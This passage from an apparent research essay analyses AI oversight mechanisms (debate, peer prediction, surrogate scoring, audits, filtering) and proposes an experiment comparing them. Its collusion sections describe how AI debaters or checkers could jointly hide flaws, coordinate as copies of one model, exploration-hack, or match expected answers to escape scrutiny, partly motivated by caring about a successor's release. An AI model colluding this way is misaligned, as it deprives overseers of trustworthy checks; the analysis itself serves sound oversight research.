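Paying more for honesty than for collusion may still not make players honest. Two further versions of the Halloween game, each with four players, used payments of the kind Jurca and Faltings propose. In the first, unanimous answers were no longer an equilibrium. In the second, they paid only 15 cents a round, compared with 50 cents for honesty. Both changes stopped nearly all groups from settling on a single answer, but no game ended with everyone honest, and only 16% to 20% of players were honest throughout. Many seemed to answer roughly at random, perhaps because the payments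 were hard to understand. Players in the second version averaged 57 cents a round, more than the 50 cents for honesty, so as a group they lost no money by being dishonest.

### A few trusted reports

A principal can also compare some reports with those of a trusted checker, as in a random audit. The number of trusted comparisons needed depends on how much agents gain by colluding. Suppose everyone always says "sound" under the quadratic rule, and the principal uses a trusted report for one comparison in 100. A checker who saw a flaw loses 0.211 points by reporting it if the principal compares her with a colluding peer, and expects to gain 0.113 if the principal compares her with the trusted checker. For honesty to raise her expected score, the trusted comparison would have to count about 185 times as much as an ordinary one. All of her incentive to be honest would then come from the trusted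 reports, and the comparisons with peers would only weaken it.

Trusted reports are more useful when the payment rule doesn't reward constant answers. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, a checker whose peers always say "sound" earns nothing whichever answer she gives, so even a small weight on trusted comparisons makes honesty the better choice. Collusion on a shared pattern is harder to break, because the trusted comparisons would have to outweigh the extra payment that checkers get from following the pattern.

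### Whether debaters would collude

Debate has a simpler defence. Checkers can all profit by agreeing to say "sound", but two debaters can't both profit from colluding, because the winner gains exactly what the loser loses. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1. Alice defends a false answer, and Bob knows where the flaw is. If he points it out, he earns 1 instead of −1. Alice would have to give him at least 2 points to make up for staying silent, which is all she would gain from his silence.

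This defence disappears if both debaters can win, as they could in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. Training with such a format could reward the debaters for approving each other's work. Giving both debaters a bonus for honesty would create the same problem, because the judge can't measure honesty directly and the debaters could earn the bonus by telling matching lies.

But if the total is always zero, collusion doesn't lower the pair's combined score either. Over many debates, Alice and Bob could take turns losing and each average zero, the same as two equally good honest debaters. If they both care even slightly about something outside the game, such as whether the developer releases their successor, that could be reason enough to hide a flaw, since their average scores wouldn't suffer. If Bob valued the release at more than 2 points, he would keep quiet about the flaw even in a single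 debate.

An agreement to collude normally breaks down because each debater could win by betraying the other. That incentive exists only if each debater prefers its own win. Two copies of one model might have no such preference, and each might expect the other to reason the same way. The binding commitments mentioned in UK AISI's agenda could remove the incentive even between different models.

One reply is that training doesn't require the debaters to want to win. Whenever Bob happens to expose a lie, the reward makes him more likely to do so again and makes Alice less likely to tell that kind of lie. This happens even if one set of weights plays both parts, because the reward depends on what the model did in each part. Bob did behave like a rival in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, but those debaters had no apparent reason to collude. This reply also doesn't deal with exploration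 hacking, because if both copies avoid mentioning a certain kind of flaw, the rewards won't reveal that they are avoiding it.

A developer could instead choose different models for the two sides. Two papers give some reason to do this. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) found that copies of one model can coordinate to break a rule without being told to, more so in larger groups and less so in mixed ones. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents checking each other's work can drift into mutual approval. But a weaker opponent may miss flaws that a copy of Alice would have found. Different models can also share a goal, in which case the zero-sum rewards again don't penalize them for colluding.

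A judge that is a third copy of the same model could collude too. Block-sensitivity debate relies less on Bob, because a developer could have a simple program make his random draw, if the program can work out how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims. Alice would then risk exposure even if Bob colluded with her, as long as the final judge did not.

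## Using debate and the other mechanisms together

Checkers who collude can all score well by giving the same false answer, while a debater can win by exposing it. But peer scores need only computation, without the judge that every debate requires. Combining debate with peer scoring might cover some of the weaknesses of each. Prover-estimator debate already does this, and researchers have measured opinions before and after debates. Two other designs, using debate as an audit and using peer scores as a filter for debate, have not been tested.

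### Debate as the audit

A principal who can't look up the answer to an audited question could settle it by debate:

1. Agents give a probability for every claim.
2. The principal then picks a small random share of the claims.
3. Two debaters argue over each of these before a judge.
4. The principal scores the forecasts for these claims against the verdicts.

A few debates then give agents an incentive on every question. But verdicts can be wrong, so the principal must also know how often they are.

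Suppose an agent is 90% sure of a claim, and debates reach the right verdict 80% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. The chance that the judge will accept the claim is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If a proper scoring rule uses the judge's verdict as the outcome, it rewards an honest forecast of that verdict, so the agent should report 74%, and an agent who is certain of the claim should report only 80%.

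If both sides know the error rate, the principal can convert 74% back to 90%. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, correct the score instead, so the agent doesn't need to know the error rate. Let e₁ be the share of true claims that debates reject, and e₀ the share of false claims that they accept. S(r, 1) and S(r, 0) are the ordinary scores of a forecast r for a true and a false claim. If the judge accepts the claim, the agent earns

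[(1 − e₀) S(r, 1) − e₁ S(r, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

and if the judge rejects it, the agent earns

[(1 − e₁) S(r, 0) − e₀ S(r, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

Under the quadratic rule, a forecast of 0.9 scores 0.99 if the claim is true and 0.19 if it is false. With both error rates at 0.2, the corrected score is 1.257 if the claim is accepted and −0.077 if it is rejected. The corrected scores average 0.8 × 1.257 − 0.2 × 0.077 = 0.99 for a true claim and 0.19 for a false one, the same as scoring against the truth. A forecaster who thinks the claim is 90% likely to be true therefore still does best by reporting 90%.

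The correction adds noise. For this agent, it raises the standard deviation of the score from 0.24 to 0.58, so the principal needs about six times as many audits to measure the average score as precisely. As debate verdicts get closer to chance, the correction's denominator approaches zero and the noise grows without limit.

Liu and Chen can estimate the error rates without an answer key, from three reports on each question. The same calculation would work with three debates per document. If each debate erred as often as a checker in the running example, one debate would end in a verdict of "flawed" 22% of the time, two given debates would both do so 10.6% of the time, and all three would 6.9% of the time. A principal who knows whether most documents are flawed can calculate both error rates and the share of flawed documents from these figures. But the calculation assumes that the debates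 err independently. If all three always made the same mistakes, they would always agree, and the estimated error rates would be zero.

A single correction also fails if the error rate depends on the type of question and the agent can tell the types apart. Suppose debates are right 90% of the time on mathematics and 70% on research reviews, and the principal corrects for the average of 80%. An agent who is 90% sure does best to forecast 100% on mathematics and 77% on reviews. If debates are right only 40% of the time on some other type of question, perhaps because nobody can locate the flaw, the agent does best to forecast 37%. The principal could use a separate correction for each type, but measuring the error rate for a type requires questions of that type with known answers, or independent debates. An agent who couldn't tell the types apart would still do best to forecast 90%.

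Error rates can also depend on the judge. When Carro and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 what to believe about a topic, its verdicts after a debate were right 93% of the time if the belief was correct and 8% if it was false. An agent who could guess the judge's beliefs would do best to forecast a verdict that matched them. The critic also affects the error rates. Elasky and colleagues found that in the three pairings where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, but rejected about the same share of the right ones. The principal therefore has to estimate the two error rates separately, using the same debaters as the audit. The forecasters shouldn't be among those debaters, since they could then argue for whichever verdict suited their forecasts.

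Surrogate scoring has been tested on seven sets of human judgments, where Liu and Chen's scores ranked reports much as true scores did. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project that forecast whether research findings would replicate and used surrogate scores for questions that would never be settled. Nobody appears to have used a debate's verdict as the stand-in for the true answer.

### Peer scores as a filter

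The principal can also use peer scores to choose which answers to debate. Several models answer separately, and the principal compares their answers and sends only the suspicious ones to debate. This reduces the number of debates, but it assumes that wrong answers look suspicious.

In the simplest version, two checkers read each document, and the principal calls a debate if either says "flawed". The table assumes that debates are right 80% of the time and that their errors are unrelated to the checkers':

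| | Debate every document | Filter with independent checkers | Filter with errors correlated at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents debated | 100% | 33% | 27% |
| Flawed documents caught | 80% | 73% | 63% |
| Sound documents rejected | 20% | 4% | 3% |

With independent checkers, the filter makes two thirds of the debates unnecessary and avoids most false alarms, but misses somewhat more flaws. When the checkers' errors are correlated, the procedure catches fewer flaws than the 70% a single checker catches. These figures may also be too favourable, because documents that checkers disagree about are probably harder to debate than average.

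The filter also changes agents' incentives. An agent who wants to avoid scrutiny can give the answer it expects everyone else to give, and a group that agrees on a lie will never face a debate. So the principal should also send a random share of the answers that the filter doesn't flag to debate, to estimate how many flaws the filter misses.

Kota tested a similar filter on prediction-market questions but proposed sending doubtful cases to people rather than to a debate. When all three models agreed with high confidence, which happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.9% of the time, leaving about 12 mistakes. The three models had agreed on 114 wrong answers in all, so requiring high confidence excluded most of their shared errors. Kota derived the rule from the same questions, so it might do worse on new ones.

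### Probability estimates inside a debate

In prover-estimator debate, Bob forecasts whether Alice's sub-claims are true, and Alice effectively bets against his forecasts. The rules compare his earlier estimates with his later ones, much as a self-resolving market compares early forecasts with the final one.

Bob no longer has to locate a flaw, but we must now assume that an honest Alice can find a stable argument, meaning one that still holds despite small errors in its sub-claims.

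Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out another advantage, which is that Alice's average payoff shows whether training has succeeded, even without an answer key. In practice, the difference in payoff between success and failure may be hard to measure. With ρ = 4 and three splits, an Alice who is always right can earn at least 1/256, or 0.0039, per debate. If she is right on only 80% of questions, a well-trained Bob can hold her to about 0.0031. If her payoffs had a standard deviation of just 0.1, it would take about 16,000 debates to reduce the standard error to the size of this difference. A low payoff could also result from unstable arguments rather than wrong answers.

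This full combination has been tried, but it has not yet worked. In Guan and Hou's experiment with small Llama models, training did not improve either side much.

### Reports before and after a debate

Asking people for private reports before a debate and new forecasts after it shows what the debate changed. Carro and colleagues did this with judges, so they could tell that debate had improved the judges' answers. Judges who were less confident beforehand gained about four percentage points more than the others, though this difference wasn't statistically significant.

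In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models discuss 50 political and social questions with no right answer. Depending on the group, 71% to 96% of replies expressed strong agreement when the models were told to be friendly, and 10% to 19% did when they were told to be hostile. Yet the models' final choices matched their initial ones in 92% to 97% of comparisons. A heated transcript is therefore poor evidence that the debaters changed their positions.

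A model may also change its answer just because someone asks again, rather than because of the arguments. In one test, Qian replaced the other model's argument with neutral text of the same length. A full experiment would need a control group of this kind. It would also need some questions with known answers, because a change could make an answer worse.

Neither study paid for the reports. A principal who does pay for them should score each report separately and not pay for improvement. If improvement were paid under the quadratic rule, a checker who saw "flawed" could expect to gain an extra 0.40 points by first claiming that there was no chance of a flaw, because her later forecast would then look like an improvement.

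The order of the steps matters. Peer prediction needs independent reports, and debate makes agents share what they know. If two honest checkers tell each other what they saw, both conclude that the document is probably flawed only if both saw a flaw. Their verdicts now always match, which has a large effect on a payment based on mutual information:

| | Accuracy | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
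| Separate verdicts | 86% | 0.050 |
| Discussion, then "flawed" if both saw a flaw | 89% | 0.338 |
| Discussion, then "flawed" if either saw a flaw | 83% | 0.637 |

Discussion makes the checkers slightly more accurate but raises their payment almost sevenfold. They would earn even more by saying "flawed" whenever either of them saw a flaw, although this would make them less accurate than without discussion.

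*TRACE* (2026) uses a classic result in economics to explain why agreement after discussion is weak evidence. Agents who start from a common prior and honestly exchange their probabilities will end up agreeing, whether or not the claim is true. Their shared conclusion may still be better than their separate ones, as in the second row of the table, but their agreement adds no evidence that it is correct. *TRACE* acknowledges that it assumes the result applies to language models.

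Real models may also give way to a majority. In Carro and colleagues' panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, minority judges told to hold the correct belief abandoned their answer 16.5% of the time, compared with 8.6% for those told to hold the false belief. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8% respectively, so discussion in those panels favoured the truth. In *SLMJury* (2026), no multi-agent debate was more accurate than its strongest member at judging whether answers were correct.

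A principal should therefore collect the private reports first, calculate all peer scores from them and only then start the debate. Forecasts made after that need to be scored against a different standard, such as audited answers. With models, unlike people, a developer can start a fresh copy that has never seen the debate transcript. But if the developer trains all the models on the same transcripts, they may come to share arguments and mistakes.

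### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared debate with peer prediction or the Bayesian truth serum on the same questions. Qiu and colleagues compared peer prediction with direct grading. Mytsyk and colleagues used the serum's instructions in what they call a debate, but the model argued with a user and no judge gave a verdict. Bergemann and colleagues cover peer scoring, competing agents and a weak monitor of a stronger agent within one theory, but they analyse each in a separate example and run no experiments.

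A direct comparison could look like this:

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Questions | 900 with answers known only to the researchers: a third each on programming, graduate-level science and research reports with planted flaws |
| Participants | Four copies of one strong model, then four strong models from different developers |
| Judge and expert | The same weaker model in both roles |
| Deceivers | None, one, two or three of the four, lying either separately or by agreement |
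| Methods | Direct grading, debate, peer prediction with an expert, Bayesian truth serum, and peer scores as a filter for debate |
| Cost | The same amount of computation per question for every method, with a separate count of any labelled answers used |
| Measures | Accuracy of the final verdicts, and how much more a true answer earns than a false one |

For each question, two of the four participants would debate, and if they agreed, one would have to argue the other side. Bayesian Truth Serum needs a larger crowd, so each participant could give 16 short responses. If each method had its own questions, about 900 questions per method would be enough to detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% four times out of five. Using the same questions for every method should make the comparison more precise.

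The researchers could compare payments on different scales by dividing the gap between each method's scores for true and false answers by the standard deviation of its scores. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues provide software that measures this gap for any oversight method, though someone would have to add the peer mechanisms. The theory predicts that peer prediction will do worst when three participants agree on a lie, and that debate will do worst when the judge can't check the disputed point.

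In the first stage, the researchers would use each method to score fixed answers. In the second, they would train a separate copy of the same model on each method's scores, for the same number of steps, and use the hidden answers to track each copy's accuracy. A method that separates truth from lies in the first stage could still fail in the second, once the model has time to find the method's weaknesses.
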